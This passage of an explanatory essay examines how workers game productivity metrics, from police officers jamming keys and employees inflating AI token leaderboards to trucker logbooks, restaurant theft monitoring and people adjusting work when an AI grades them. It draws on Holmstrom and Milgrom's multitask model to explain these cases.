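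This is plausible for the pile of books, as long as the stower counts correctly, but less convincing for the other tricks. The picker who logs out to escape a bad route gets a better rate but does five minutes less work. Working faster can also cause harm that the rate doesn't measure. According to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*, Democratic staff of a US Senate committee found that at least two internal Amazon studies had linked the speed of work to injuries. Amazon said the committee's report was factually wrong.

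The argument fits individual managers better than it fits the company. A manager whose throughput depends on the team's scans benefits from a fast stower the same day, while a missing book may become another team's problem weeks later. That would give managers, who are best placed to notice a trick, a reason to ignore it. They have less reason to tolerate visible idleness. One interviewee had friends who sat in the break room while clocked in, and Amazon fired them immediately.

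## What happens when companies count computer activity or AI use?

In a warehouse, a false scan can leave an error that somebody later finds, such as a missing book. Office work is harder to check because the results of advising a client or investigating a crime are difficult to count, so some employers track whether the computer is in use. A picture frame resting on the keyboard can produce the same signal as a person working. The manipulation cost, meaning the effort or expense of changing a recorded behaviour without changing the underlying quality, is close to zero.

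### Held-down keys

In May 2024 the US bank Wells Fargo fired more than a dozen employees in its wealth- and investment-management unit. According to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024), filings with the brokerage industry's regulator gave the reason as "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work". InvestmentNews reports that the filings do not specify whether the employees were at home, and that devices for faking activity sell for less than $20. The case shows that a large bank treats faking activity as grounds for dismissal, but not how long the employees did it or what work went undone.

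British police forces publish more detail. In Durham, a detective jammed a key 38 times over 12 days in the winter of 2024–25. HR Grapevine's *'Tactics to deceive'* (2025) quotes the misconduct ruling, which found that he had pretended to work for 45 of the 85 hours he was logged in. The Independent reports that his computer once logged more than 16,000 presses of the letter "i" in 90 minutes. That is about 178 a minute, slower than someone typing 40 words a minute, so a simple limit on typing speed would have missed it, even though the repetition of a single letter shows that he wasn't writing a report.

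In other cases, the keystroke total was suspicious. Avon and Somerset Police's *Detective dismissed without notice after gross misconduct outcome* (2025) describes a detective whose laptop recorded more than 21 million keystrokes in 2023. Spread over 220 eight-hour shifts, that would be about 200 a minute, with no breaks during any shift. She admitted using her phone to hold down keys so that the laptop would not go into standby. This also filled the keystroke log, which the force's professional standards department was checking.

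A check for abnormal keystrokes catches only the clumsiest ways of faking activity. A device that just moves the mouse pointer adds no keystrokes, and an employee who taps a key every few minutes looks like someone reading a long document.

The log also can't show whether a person is monitoring calls or asleep while a key is held down. Avon and Somerset Police's *Sgt X dismissed without notice after gross misconduct ruling* (2026) describes a sergeant who logged three to eight times as many keystrokes as colleagues in similar roles. She said she had weighed down the keys with a picture frame to keep the laptop awake while she monitored calls on a separate screen. The panel found gross misconduct, and the force said she had made it appear that she was working when she was not. HR Magazine's *Police officer found guilty of work avoidance tactics* describes a Leicestershire officer who held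 down a key with his watch and slept with the volume up in case anyone called.

Managers sometimes notice poor performance without keystroke data. Avon and Somerset Police's *Former officer added to barred list after gross misconduct proven* (2025) reports that a constable lost more than 100 hours of work by holding down keys between June and September 2024. The force had already given him a tutor and an action plan because of concerns about his performance before a keystroke audit exposed the deceit.

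### Why nobody knows how common it is

In September 2025 Greater Manchester Police served misconduct papers on 26 officers, staff and contractors over abnormal keystrokes, and the number later rose to 28, according to About Manchester. The force's lists of hearing outcomes for October to December 2025 and April to June 2026 contain 14 cases of key jamming. In 13 of them, the force dismissed the person or ruled that it would have dismissed them if they hadn't already left. The other person got a final written warning.

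The force said in reply to a freedom-of-information request that it had dismissed nobody for key jamming before 2025. The rise from zero therefore probably reflects when investigators started looking more than when staff started jamming keys.

The national count has the same problem. *Police sacks 50 keyboard jammers who faked working from home* (Vadgama, 2026) cites a report in The Times that UK forces dismissed more than 50 people over three years, and concludes that the issue is widespread across the country. But the count includes only people whom a force caught and dismissed. Greater Manchester's investigators acted on a tip-off, according to GB News' *Police officers dismissed for pretending to work by weighing down laptop keys*. If a force has dismissed no one, its staff may be honest or it may never have checked.

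Surveys can reach workers who haven't been caught, but the result depends on who paid for the survey, who took it and how the question was worded. A company that sells monitoring software benefits from a high figure. A panel of remote office workers can't be used to estimate the rate for the whole workforce. To see the effect of wording, suppose that 200 of 1,000 remote workers have at some point used a trick to keep a computer awake. Of these, 120 only wanted to stop the screen locking during a presentation, and 80 wanted to look busy, 20 of them in the past month. Depending on the question, a survey of this group could report 20%, 8% or 2%, even if everyone answered truthfully.

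### Why companies counted tokens

In 2026 employees at several technology companies began to inflate their AI use, a newer measure of activity, and called the practice "tokenmaxxing". A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. AI suppliers commonly charge by the token, so companies can easily get a count for each user. An AI agent, which works through a task in many steps, can use far more tokens than a person typing questions, because it may read the same files repeatedly.

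Companies wanted reluctant staff to try AI tools. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) cites a finding by DORA, a research programme on software teams, that about 30% of developers trust AI output only a little or not at all. Ranking developers by token use is also easier than measuring the value of their work, which is hard to do. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, compares this ranking to the old habit of judging programmers by the number of lines they wrote, which they could raise by writing throwaway code.

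### The rankings at Meta and Amazon

One employee built Meta's ranking without being asked and named it "Claudeonomics" after Anthropic's AI model Claude. It tracked more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026). The news site The Information revealed the ranking on 6 April 2026. Employees had used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* puts the top user at 281 billion, about 400 times that average.

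The Decoder also reports that some employees left agents running for hours to raise their numbers. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that people at the top of the ranking were producing throwaway work, which colleagues could see by reading their prompts. One engineer blamed some service failures on careless AI-written code. Gergely confirmed that the ranking was gone a day after The Information's report and attributes its removal to a backlash on social media.

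Amazon's KiroRank leaderboard scored employees on their activity on Kiro, the company's developer platform. On 12 May 2026 the Financial Times reported that staff were running AI on trivial tasks to raise their rank. Later that month Amazon withdrew the leaderboard, and Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." According to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, Treadwell said the leaderboard had been built with good intentions but had created extra costs.

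Amazon told Business Insider that KiroRank was an informal tracker made by a group of employees. Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026) also reports that the company said it never meant the tracker to promote AI use for its own sake. According to the official announcement, the ranking closed because it had achieved its goal of encouraging staff to use AI. Employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost, and some admitted they had cheated. These explanations could both be true, since a ranking can persuade people to try AI and then encourage them to waste it.

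### A number that wasn't supposed to count

Amazon had told employees that their token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several told the Financial Times they worried managers were watching it anyway (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*). They had some reason to worry. The Decoder reports that Amazon had a target of more than 80% for AI use, which would give managers a motive to notice who was holding the figure down. One employee told 404 Media about cheating after managers complained of too little AI use. According to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*, the complaint came during a performance review.

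An employee who mostly believes the assurance may still set an agent to work on a pointless task. Doing so takes a few minutes, and the company pays for the tokens. If there is a 5% chance that a low number will harm the employee's career, the effort may seem worthwhile. To remove the incentive, the company would have to convince staff that managers ignore the number, which is difficult while everyone can see it.

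A software engineer at Microsoft, which also had a token ranking, described this defensive reasoning to Gergely. The engineer was fairly new, worried about job security, and wanted to avoid seeming to use too little AI, not to top the ranking. So the engineer asked an AI questions that the documentation already answered, had it build prototypes of features nobody planned to use, and gave it tasks that were faster to do by hand.

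Salesforce made the minimum explicit. An engineer there told Gergely about a desktop tool that showed each developer's spending and the expected minimum, most recently $100 for one AI coding tool and $70 for another. Staff could also look up their colleagues' spending, and many aimed slightly above the average. If everyone spends 10% more than the previous month's average, spending doubles in about seven months, even if nobody has more work for the AI to do.

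Workers can inflate their usage for enjoyment as well as out of fear. Tech Newsday quotes the Amazon employee who inflated their usage after the review as saying that automating the prompts was "the most fun I’ve had at work". Burawoy's machine operators also enjoyed beating their target, but they had to make parts to do it.

### How much of it was waste?

The admissions are good evidence that people gamed these rankings, but the token totals do not show how much, because tokens an agent uses on an abandoned prototype count the same as tokens it uses to fix a serious fault. Gergely estimates that Meta's 60.2 trillion tokens would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, and perhaps $100 million or more with a discount. Both figures include tokens spent on useful work.

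Surveying workers to count how many game the ranking is also a poor way to estimate the waste. If 1% of Meta's 85,000 employees each wasted a tenth of what the top user consumed, they would account for about 40% of all the tokens. If half the workforce, fifty times as many people, each wasted 10 million tokens, the waste would be less than 1% of the total.

High AI bills are ambiguous for the same reason. Rogelberg (2026), in *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*, reports that Uber spent its entire AI budget for 2026 in four months and then capped each employee at $1,500 a month. Pointless use could have contributed to the overspending, but so could employees finding the tools more useful than Uber had expected when it set the budget. Distinguishing these causes requires looking at what employees produced with the tokens.

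It also requires knowing what the company wanted. One long-serving Meta engineer suspected that the real aim was to collect records of employees using AI, which Meta could use to train its next coding model. If so, extra usage would have partly served that aim, although an agent left running for hours without a real task is unlikely to produce good training data. The engineer had no direct evidence for this, and an employee had built the ranking independently.

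### In defence of the rankings

The financial analyst Gil Luria, while criticising Amazon's incentives, told Roytburg that people rarely change how they work without a push. Conaway, also a critic overall, accepts that a ranking can get hesitant developers to experiment, and that a team can't benefit from a tool it never tries. A ranking can also identify heavy users with methods worth copying. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result.

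The best example is Shopify, an e-commerce company, which in 2025 built the first token ranking that Gergely knows of, when the tools were weaker and developers had less reason to use them. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the biggest spenders what they were doing, so anyone using tokens for show risked an awkward conversation. Shopify later renamed the ranking a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. It also began cutting off people's access when their spending jumped within a day, until they confirmed the jump was deliberate.

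The evidence that rankings spread the habit of using AI is still weak. It comes from the Shopify executive who ran the scheme there and from Amazon's own claim of success. Neither company has published a comparison with similar teams without a ranking, and AI tools improved so much over this period that usage would probably have risen anyway. Conaway has also heard of developers who kept their best prompts to themselves to stay ahead of colleagues, which works against the aim of spreading good methods.

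Even if the defence is right, it justifies counting who has started to use AI more than ranking people by volume. Jake Paul, an analyst quoted by SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, distinguishes between asking whether employees use AI at all and counting their tokens per quarter. A developer who goes from 100 billion tokens to 200 billion would climb Meta's top 250 despite having formed the habit long ago, while one who tries the tool and goes from no tokens to a few million would not.

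## Does closer monitoring improve the work or move the problem elsewhere?

An employer who discovers that workers are holding down keys or submitting pointless prompts can record more of what they do or use a device that is harder to fool. This may improve the work, because people who can no longer cheat have to earn their pay honestly, or it may cause displacement, as people turn to something the device doesn't record. Field studies have found both effects, and an economic model from 1991 helps explain why the results differ from job to job.

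### A job with two tasks

Economists were long puzzled that so many employees earn a fixed wage, since standard theory implied that employers should pay for measured output wherever they could. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, offered the explanation that many jobs combine several tasks and employers can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, opponents of a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores preferred fixed salaries because they expected teachers paid by test scores to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

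In a simple version of the model, a worker puts effort t₁ into a task the employer measures and effort t₂ into one it can't measure. The employer pays a bonus of α for each unit of t₁. Effort has a personal cost to the worker, C, which first falls and then rises, because people would rather do some work than none. The worker adds to t₁ until one more unit would cost as much as the bonus, but adds to t₂ only until more would be a burden, because t₂ earns no bonus.

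The effect of the bonus on the second task depends on how much harder that task becomes to add to when the worker does one more unit of the first task (C₁₂) or of the second (C₂₂). For every unit the worker adds to t₁, t₂ changes by −C₁₂/C₂₂. If the tasks compete for the same time or attention, C₁₂ is positive and the worker does less of the second task as t₁ rises.

In an invented example, an order picker divides effort between picking items (t₁), which a scanner counts, and checking them for damage (t₂), which it doesn't. The cost of effort is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6(t₁ + t₂), so each added unit of picking displaces half a unit of checking. The warehouse needs both, so the value of the work to it is picking multiplied by checking.

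| Bonus per unit of picking | Picking | Checking | Value to the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The small bonus helps, but the largest one triples the metric and makes the work worthless. The result reverses if checking makes picking easier, for instance because a tidy crate is quicker to fill. With a cost of ½t₁² + ½t₂² − ½t₁t₂ − 2(t₁ + t₂), picking and checking again both start at 4, but a bonus of 3 raises picking to 8 and checking to 6.

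Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus for the employer, as long as the worker does some of both tasks:

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of each task is worth to the employer, and C₁₁ is the counterpart of C₂₂ for the first task. r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the random error in the measurement. The denominator lowers the bonus when the measure is noisy, because the worker's pay then depends partly on luck. The numerator lowers it when the bonus draws effort away from the unmeasured task. Perfect measurement would reduce σ² to zero but leave the numerator unchanged.

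In the extreme case, the worker finds an hour on either task equally tiring, so any bonus for the measured task draws all the effort to it. If the unmeasured task is essential, as a builder's attention to detail may be to a homeowner, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time.

### Electronic logs in trucks

American trucking provides a large real-world test of closer monitoring. Federal rules have limited interstate truckers' hours since the 1930s, and Levinson writes in *'Data Driven' Review* that truckers, their employers and their customers have got around the limits ever since. A driver could hide an hour of driving by writing a false entry in a paper log. On 18 December 2017, the government began requiring nearly all trucks to carry an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records driving time automatically. Stricter enforcement followed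 on 1 April 2018. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, tested this with data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Their control group was eight large carriers that had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. They compared changes at small carriers with changes at these eight over the same period, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a busy season.

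According to a summary by the University of Arkansas, carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations and 26% more unsafe driving violations after the mandate. Unsafe driving includes speeding, following too closely and changing lanes often. Crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen.

*Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an earlier MHL News article by the same researchers, gives the underlying counts. Before the mandate, 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators found an intentional hours violation, such as a false log. The share fell to 8.0% under light enforcement and 6.0% under strict enforcement. Owner-operators' unsafe-driving violations rose about 43%, from 248 a week in the first eight months of 2017 to 356 a week in the same months of 2018. The increase was 18.6% at carriers with two to six trucks and 6.5% at large carriers. The published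 estimate of 26% is lower than the raw increase at least partly because it subtracts the change in the control group. Weekly crashes rose by 11.6% among owner-operators and were almost unchanged at the large carriers.

### Why an accurate record did not prevent crashes

The devices were supposed to reduce crashes by reducing fatigue, but they also gave drivers a reason to hurry. Most long-distance truckers earn by the mile. Suppose a driver used to cover 660 miles in 12 hours, averaging 55 miles an hour, and the device now enforces an 11-hour limit. The driver can accept pay for 55 fewer miles or raise the average speed to 60. The log shows full compliance either way. According to the University of Arkansas summary, research has found only a fairly limited link between fatal truck crashes and fatigue, and a much stronger link between fatal crashes and unsafe driving. Driving an hour less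 but faster can therefore make the road more dangerous.

The mandate left other pressures in place. Karen Levy, who wrote the book that Levinson reviewed, told Truckers News that many drivers see the real problems as low pay and "detention time", the hours they spend waiting at customers' premises. According to MHL News, large carriers can avoid much of the wait by leaving spare trailers for customers to fill, while small carriers usually have to wait for a crew to load the truck. Small carriers therefore lose more miles to the same limit on hours.

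The devices are also easier to falsify than regulators hoped. During International Roadcheck, a three-day inspection campaign in May 2026, inspectors issued 146 orders taking drivers off the road for tampering, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. In November, *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reported that the trucking regulator had removed 133 devices from its approved list, the most it had ever removed at one time.

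The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance found that carriers cited for tampering with electronic logging devices had an estimated crash rate 55.7% higher than other carriers (Lockridge, 2026, *ELD Tampering Associated With Higher Crash Rates and Out of Service Rates*). The alliance warns that this is only an association. Inspectors also took the tampering carriers' vehicles off the road more often. Falsifying a log doesn't cause mechanical faults such as worn brakes, so some of these carriers probably neglect safety in general, and tampering may be more a symptom of that neglect than a cause of the crashes.

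### Did the logs cause the speeding?

Steve Bryan, chief executive of the data firm Vigillo, disputed the finding that speeding rose when the researchers released their first results. He told CCJ, a trucking magazine, that speeding violations across the industry were dramatically lower in the eight months after April 2018 than in the eight months before. Bryan credited telematics systems, which report a truck's speed to the office and which carriers often buy with the logging device. He did not dispute the finding on crashes.

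Both sets of figures could be accurate, because speeding could fall across the industry and still rise among owner-operators, who have no manager watching their speed. LPE Project's *labor under many eyes* argues that the mandate gave companies a base for much wider surveillance of drivers. If so, large companies began to record the behaviour their drivers might otherwise have shifted to, while owner-operators did not record their own.

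Bryan's comparison is also the weaker test of the mandate. His first eight months ran from August to March and his second from April to November, so differences in weather and traffic could have changed the number of speeding tickets. More than three of the first eight months came after the mandate started. Scott and colleagues compared the same months of two years and separated carriers by size.

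Their own causal claim has three main weaknesses:

- **More driving.** Small carriers may have driven more miles in 2018 because demand for freight was high. The researchers adjusted for national freight spending and for the number of registered carriers, but neither shows how many miles small carriers drove.
- **Different carriers.** The eight large companies may have responded differently to the economy for reasons unrelated to logging. A National Academies appendix notes that owner-operators who lease their services to a carrier receive higher rates, which can give them more reason to break safety rules.
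- **More attention from police.** A government report to Congress says the devices reduced the time officials spend checking logs and freed them for other safety work. Officers may therefore have recorded more unsafe driving without drivers behaving any worse.

The pattern across carriers makes these explanations less likely to account for the whole result. Unsafe-driving violations rose most among owner-operators, who had the most hours violations before the mandate, less at carriers with a few trucks, and least at large carriers. Officers with more free time should have caught more speeding trucks from carriers of every size, since they usually notice the speed before they know who owns the truck. *Men at Work…Unsafely*, a later study, also found improvement only in the behaviour the device records. The mandate closed the gap between men and women in complying with hours rules, but not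 the gap in unsafe driving.

There is therefore strong evidence that hours violations fell, and fairly good evidence that some small carriers drove less safely as a result. It is less certain that the mandate increased crashes, because the number of crashes depends heavily on miles driven. A small benefit is also hard to rule out, since 1,844 crashes a year is a small fraction of the national total. Later data have not settled the question. According to FreightWaves' *DOT*, the report to Congress said that new hours rules, pandemic exemptions and a drug-testing database had made the mandate's effect on safety hard to isolate.

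### False pledges in a call centre

Closer monitoring worked better against fraud in telephone fundraising. In an experiment published in 2002, Daniel Nagin and three colleagues studied 768 employees of a US telemarketing company who asked people to donate to non-profit organisations. Callers could report pledges that nobody had made, and the company could catch them by phoning the supposed donors. The researchers varied how often the company checked.

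The researchers wanted to test the idea of the "rational cheater", which MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* uses for an employee who weighs the gain from cheating against the risk of getting caught. To take invented figures, if a caller earns 50 cents by reporting a false pledge and loses $5 if caught, lying pays as long as the chance of detection is below 10%. Raising the rate of checks from 5% to 15% should then stop every rational cheater.

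Some callers invented far more pledges when the checks became rarer, but many did not exploit the change. According to Innovation Growth Lab, those who did tended to see the employer as unfair or uncaring. People inclined to cheat may also judge their employers more harshly, so this doesn't prove that better treatment would have made them honest. The results do show that an employer who checks everyone more often spends part of the effort on people who wouldn't have cheated anyway. The review adds that closer monitoring may harm their motivation.

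The checks gave callers little chance to switch to another way of committing the same fraud, because a donor who has promised nothing will tell the company so, however well the caller fills in the form.

### Theft in restaurants

When 392 American restaurants monitored their servers for theft, servers who had been stealing seem to have switched to another way of earning money. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied a program called Restaurant Guard, which searched the restaurants' sales records for signs of theft and sent managers a weekly report naming the servers involved. In one common trick, the "wagon wheel", a server takes cash for a drink, moves that drink on the computer to another table that has ordered the same one, and keeps the cash. The program reported only blatant cases, worth an average of $108 a week per restaurant, because a false accusation could do a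 lot of damage.

The five restaurant chains introduced the program at different times, following the schedule of the vendor's installation team, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had it with those still waiting. The vendor also ran the program on older records, which let the researchers measure theft from before managers could see the reports.

Detected theft fell by 22%, or about $24 a week per restaurant. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, or about 7%, and drink sales rose by 10.5%. The average tip rose by about 0.3 percentage points from 14.8%, which suggests slightly better service. Most of the change came from servers who stayed. Servers with a record of detected theft were more likely to leave, but apparently by choice, since they seldom left within two weeks of a report about them.

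Pierce and colleagues explain the gain with Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Servers earned much of their income from tips, so when stealing became riskier, they put more effort into selling and serving. But the extra revenue was more than 100 times the fall in detected theft, and the researchers acknowledge that some of it may come from a drop in undetected theft. If a server stopped pocketing $50 a night that the program had missed, recorded revenue would rise by $50 a night without any extra sales.

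The restaurants benefit either way, and higher revenue is also evidence against harmful displacement. If servers had switched entirely to scams outside the six types the program recognised, detected theft would have fallen while revenue stayed the same. The rise in revenue rules out a complete switch, although some servers may still have found new ways to steal. The researchers' week-by-week estimates cover the first twenty weeks after the program arrived, and new scams might take longer to spread.

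### Hand washing with and without monitoring

In a longer test, Bradley Staats, Hengchen Dai, David Hofmann and Katherine Milkman studied electronic monitoring of hand washing among more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for over three years, according to WashU's *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*. Each caregiver wore a badge that let a system record whether they cleaned their hands when the guidelines required it.

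KevinMD's *solving health cares hand washing puzzle* (2018) reports that hand-washing compliance rose when the monitoring began and kept improving until month 20. It then declined, and after three years it was back to its first-month level, which was still better than before the programme. The researchers calculated that the remaining gain would take ten years to disappear at this pace. Workers without badges did not change their habits, so a general hygiene campaign is unlikely to explain the improvement.

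Staats, Dai and colleagues (2017) report in their abstract that when some hospital units stopped monitoring individual caregivers, hand-hygiene compliance fell below its level before the monitoring started. They concluded that managers can't just "monitor and forget". Caregivers may have come to wash their hands for the sake of the record and lost some of their own reasons for doing it. But these units weren't chosen at random, and managers who had lost interest in hygiene might have both ended the monitoring and let standards slip.

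The hand-hygiene study is a weaker test than the restaurant study of whether monitoring moves the problem elsewhere. A badge system can record that a caregiver used a dispenser, but not whether they washed thoroughly or spent less time with the patient afterwards. The hospital's goal is fewer infections, and better compliance alone does not show that infections fell.

### When to expect improvement

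The truckers and restaurant servers differed mainly in how they could recover the income they lost. Servers who stole less could sell more drinks, which also benefited the restaurant, while truckers who drove fewer hours could drive faster, which endangered themselves and others. Drivers paid by the hour would have had less reason to speed, so if this explanation is right, unsafe driving should have risen mainly among those paid by the mile. Comparing the two groups would test the displacement claim better than looking at total crashes.

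The way employers pay workers can also tempt them into the misbehavior that monitoring is supposed to control. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* describes a field experiment with more than 80 call-centre workers and over 6,500 calls to donors. Paying workers based on their performance relative to each other made them more productive than a fixed wage did, but also led to considerable cheating and sabotage of colleagues.

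The effect of monitoring also depends on how much of the harm comes from the monitored behaviour. An invented pledge is itself the harm the fundraiser wants to prevent, so preventing one is a gain unless the caller does something worse instead. An extra hour at the wheel is only one of many things that make a crash more likely. Monitoring can still help in such cases if people have little to gain from taking the other risks. Pierce and colleagues cite a study by Esther Duflo and co-workers, who monitored teachers' attendance and found no shift away from other tasks. They also cite research on corruption in which closing off one kind of misconduct may have encouraged another.

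Employers can respond to displacement by monitoring the second behaviour too. For trucks, this would mean tracking or limiting speed. The research arm of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association accepted that the devices had not improved safety, but warned in Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals* that campaigners might use the study to argue for mandatory speed limiters. A limiter would stop drivers from speeding, but they could still save time by following other vehicles too closely or skipping brake checks.

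Holmstrom and Milgrom's model offers two alternatives. One is to make the competing behaviour less rewarding, for example by paying truckers for their time, including time spent waiting. The other is to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A warehouse could assign damage checks to a second worker on a fixed wage, but a haulage company can't have one driver decide how long to drive and another how fast.

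## Do people behave differently when an AI grades them?

Truckers and hospital caregivers know what their devices record, but people graded by an AI often have to guess its criteria. *When algorithms evaluate people* reports that applicants who record an AI video interview get no feedback and often can't tell how the system evaluates them. The article also cites industry surveys in which the share of organisations using AI in hiring rose from 26% to 43% in one year. Drivers can learn a platform's rules by trial and error and by asking each other, but an applicant may have only one attempt and has to rely on what they already believe about AI.

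What applicants believe about an AI grader can make their scores less valid, even before anyone learns how it actually scores them. Suppose two applicants are equally analytical and would normally rate themselves 5 out of 7. One expects the AI to score analytical people higher and answers 6, while the other has no views on AI and answers 5. Their scores differ only because of what they believe about AI.

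### Twenty captions for a person or for ChatGPT

*When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports a November 2024 experiment with 208 online workers in the United States. Each worker wrote captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of daily life. The researchers told about half the workers that a graduate would grade their captions and told the rest that ChatGPT would. Neither group knew about the other. The researchers told everyone that a good caption was interesting, effortful and accurate. Workers received $8 for taking part, plus $1 for every caption that ranked in the top 30% for its image.

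Three graduate students and ChatGPT (the model GPT-4o) then graded all the captions from 0 to 9, whichever grader the writer had expected.

| | Writers expecting a human | Writers expecting ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT | 6.32 | 6.05 |
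| Average grade from the students | 4.97 | 5.07 |

The $1 bonus went to the top three in ten captions, so a lenient grader would not have made it easier to win. Adding two points to every caption would have helped people reach a fixed threshold, such as 7 points, but would not have changed their ranking. This rules out the explanation that people relaxed because they thought ChatGPT was an easy marker.

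Workers may also have believed that ChatGPT gives long captions higher scores, or that it can't distinguish good captions from mediocre ones. Either belief would give them less reason to take care under any bonus scheme.

### Was the work worse?

ChatGPT gave higher grades to the captions written for a human, while the students gave slightly higher grades to the ones written for ChatGPT. Length explains much of the difference. An extra 100 characters raised a caption's grade by about 1 point from the students and half a point from ChatGPT. The captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer, which should have raised the students' grades by about 0.22 points. Those grades were only 0.10 points higher, so at equal length they would have been about 0.12 points lower. By the same arithmetic, ChatGPT's grades would have been about 0.38 points lower.

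Almog and colleagues estimated that captions written for ChatGPT scored 12% to 21% of a standard deviation lower than equally long captions written for a human, depending on who graded them and how. This gap is small. If grades follow a bell curve, the caption written for a human would get the higher grade about 53% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

The comparison at equal length is also weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment, because the researchers assigned workers to graders at random but the workers chose how much to write. A caption of 250 characters was average for one group and long for the other, so its writer in the second group may have been unusually diligent. An employer who wants detailed captions and trusts the students' grades would have received slightly better work from the people who expected ChatGPT to grade them.

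That employer would also save money. Grading everything cost $11.67 with ChatGPT and $6,480 with the students, who needed 54 hours each on average.

### More outside help

The researchers used pasted text as their main sign that a worker had outside help, for instance from ChatGPT. The sign is imperfect because someone can ask a chatbot a question and then type the caption, as one participant did after asking about an umbrella in a photograph. Pasting was 9.7 percentage points more common among workers who expected ChatGPT to grade them. It also explains why those workers were faster. Typed captions took nearly three times as long as pasted ones, and the groups no longer differed in time once the researchers analyzed typed and pasted captions separately.

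But pasting does not explain the lower quality. The students gave pasted captions higher grades, so more pasting should have raised the group's average, and it did raise the average of the students' grades. ChatGPT gave lower grades to the workers who expected it to grade them, whether they pasted or typed. The students' grades showed no significant difference between the groups for either pasted or typed captions, so the evidence for worse work comes from ChatGPT's grades and from the comparison at equal length.

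People may seek more help when an AI grades them because they expect a human to disapprove. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI when a human evaluator could see them relying on it. When the same workers ranked colleagues by how many answers each would get right, they marked someone down more for following three extra AI recommendations than for one wrong answer.

The increase in pasting depends on a few people, though. Of the 208 workers, 26 pasted in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, and they produced more than 70% of all pasted captions. The groups differ by about 200 pasted captions, which ten such workers could produce. If 18 of the 26 were in the ChatGPT group and 8 in the other, that alone would account for most of the difference. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about once in 13 times.

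Almog and colleagues suggest that people try harder for a human because they value human approval more. Workers with a human grader expected to be somewhat happier about a high score than workers with an AI grader (4.41 against 4.09 on a five-point scale). *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026) offers some support from programming lessons. The researchers gave learners the same feedback but told some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human teaching assistant. Learners who believed the assistant was real spent more time on the task and wrote longer programs than those who were told about the AI. Learners who doubted that the assistant was real did the least. But the researchers could not assign belief at random, and keen learners may also be more trusting.

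### Presenting a more analytical self

Applicants may describe themselves differently when an AI grades them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, PNAS, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people, which found that people stress their analytical traits and play down their intuition when they expect an AI to assess them. The paper calls this the "AI assessment effect".

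In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college and rated how they would approach an unspecified task. Compared with people who expected a human to assess them, those who expected an AI agreed more with statements such as "I would figure things out logically" (6.00 against 5.59 out of 7) and less with statements about following their feelings (4.20 against 4.82). They also thought the AI put much more weight on analytical traits than a human would.

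In a later study where the answers had consequences, 1,789 people applying to join a paid research pool ranked eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least descriptive of themselves. The researchers added up the ranks of the four analytical traits. The sum is 10 if all four come first, 26 if they come last, and 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed. The median was 18 for people who expected a human assessor and 16 for those who expected an algorithm.

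Two further experiments tested whether beliefs about AI caused the shift. Goergen and colleagues asked some participants to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, and these participants then presented themselves much as they would to a human assessor. When the instructions asked why an algorithm might also focus on emotion and intuition, participants presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people with a human assessor did. These results are good evidence that beliefs about AI caused the shift, but many more people dropped out of the groups that had to write something, so the groups may not have been fully comparable.

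### Who would get the job?

The best-known figure from this research comes from a study in which people described their approach to tasks twice, at least four days apart. Some did so once for an AI and once for a human. If an employer accepted everyone who averaged above 6 on the seven-point scale, 27% of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them.

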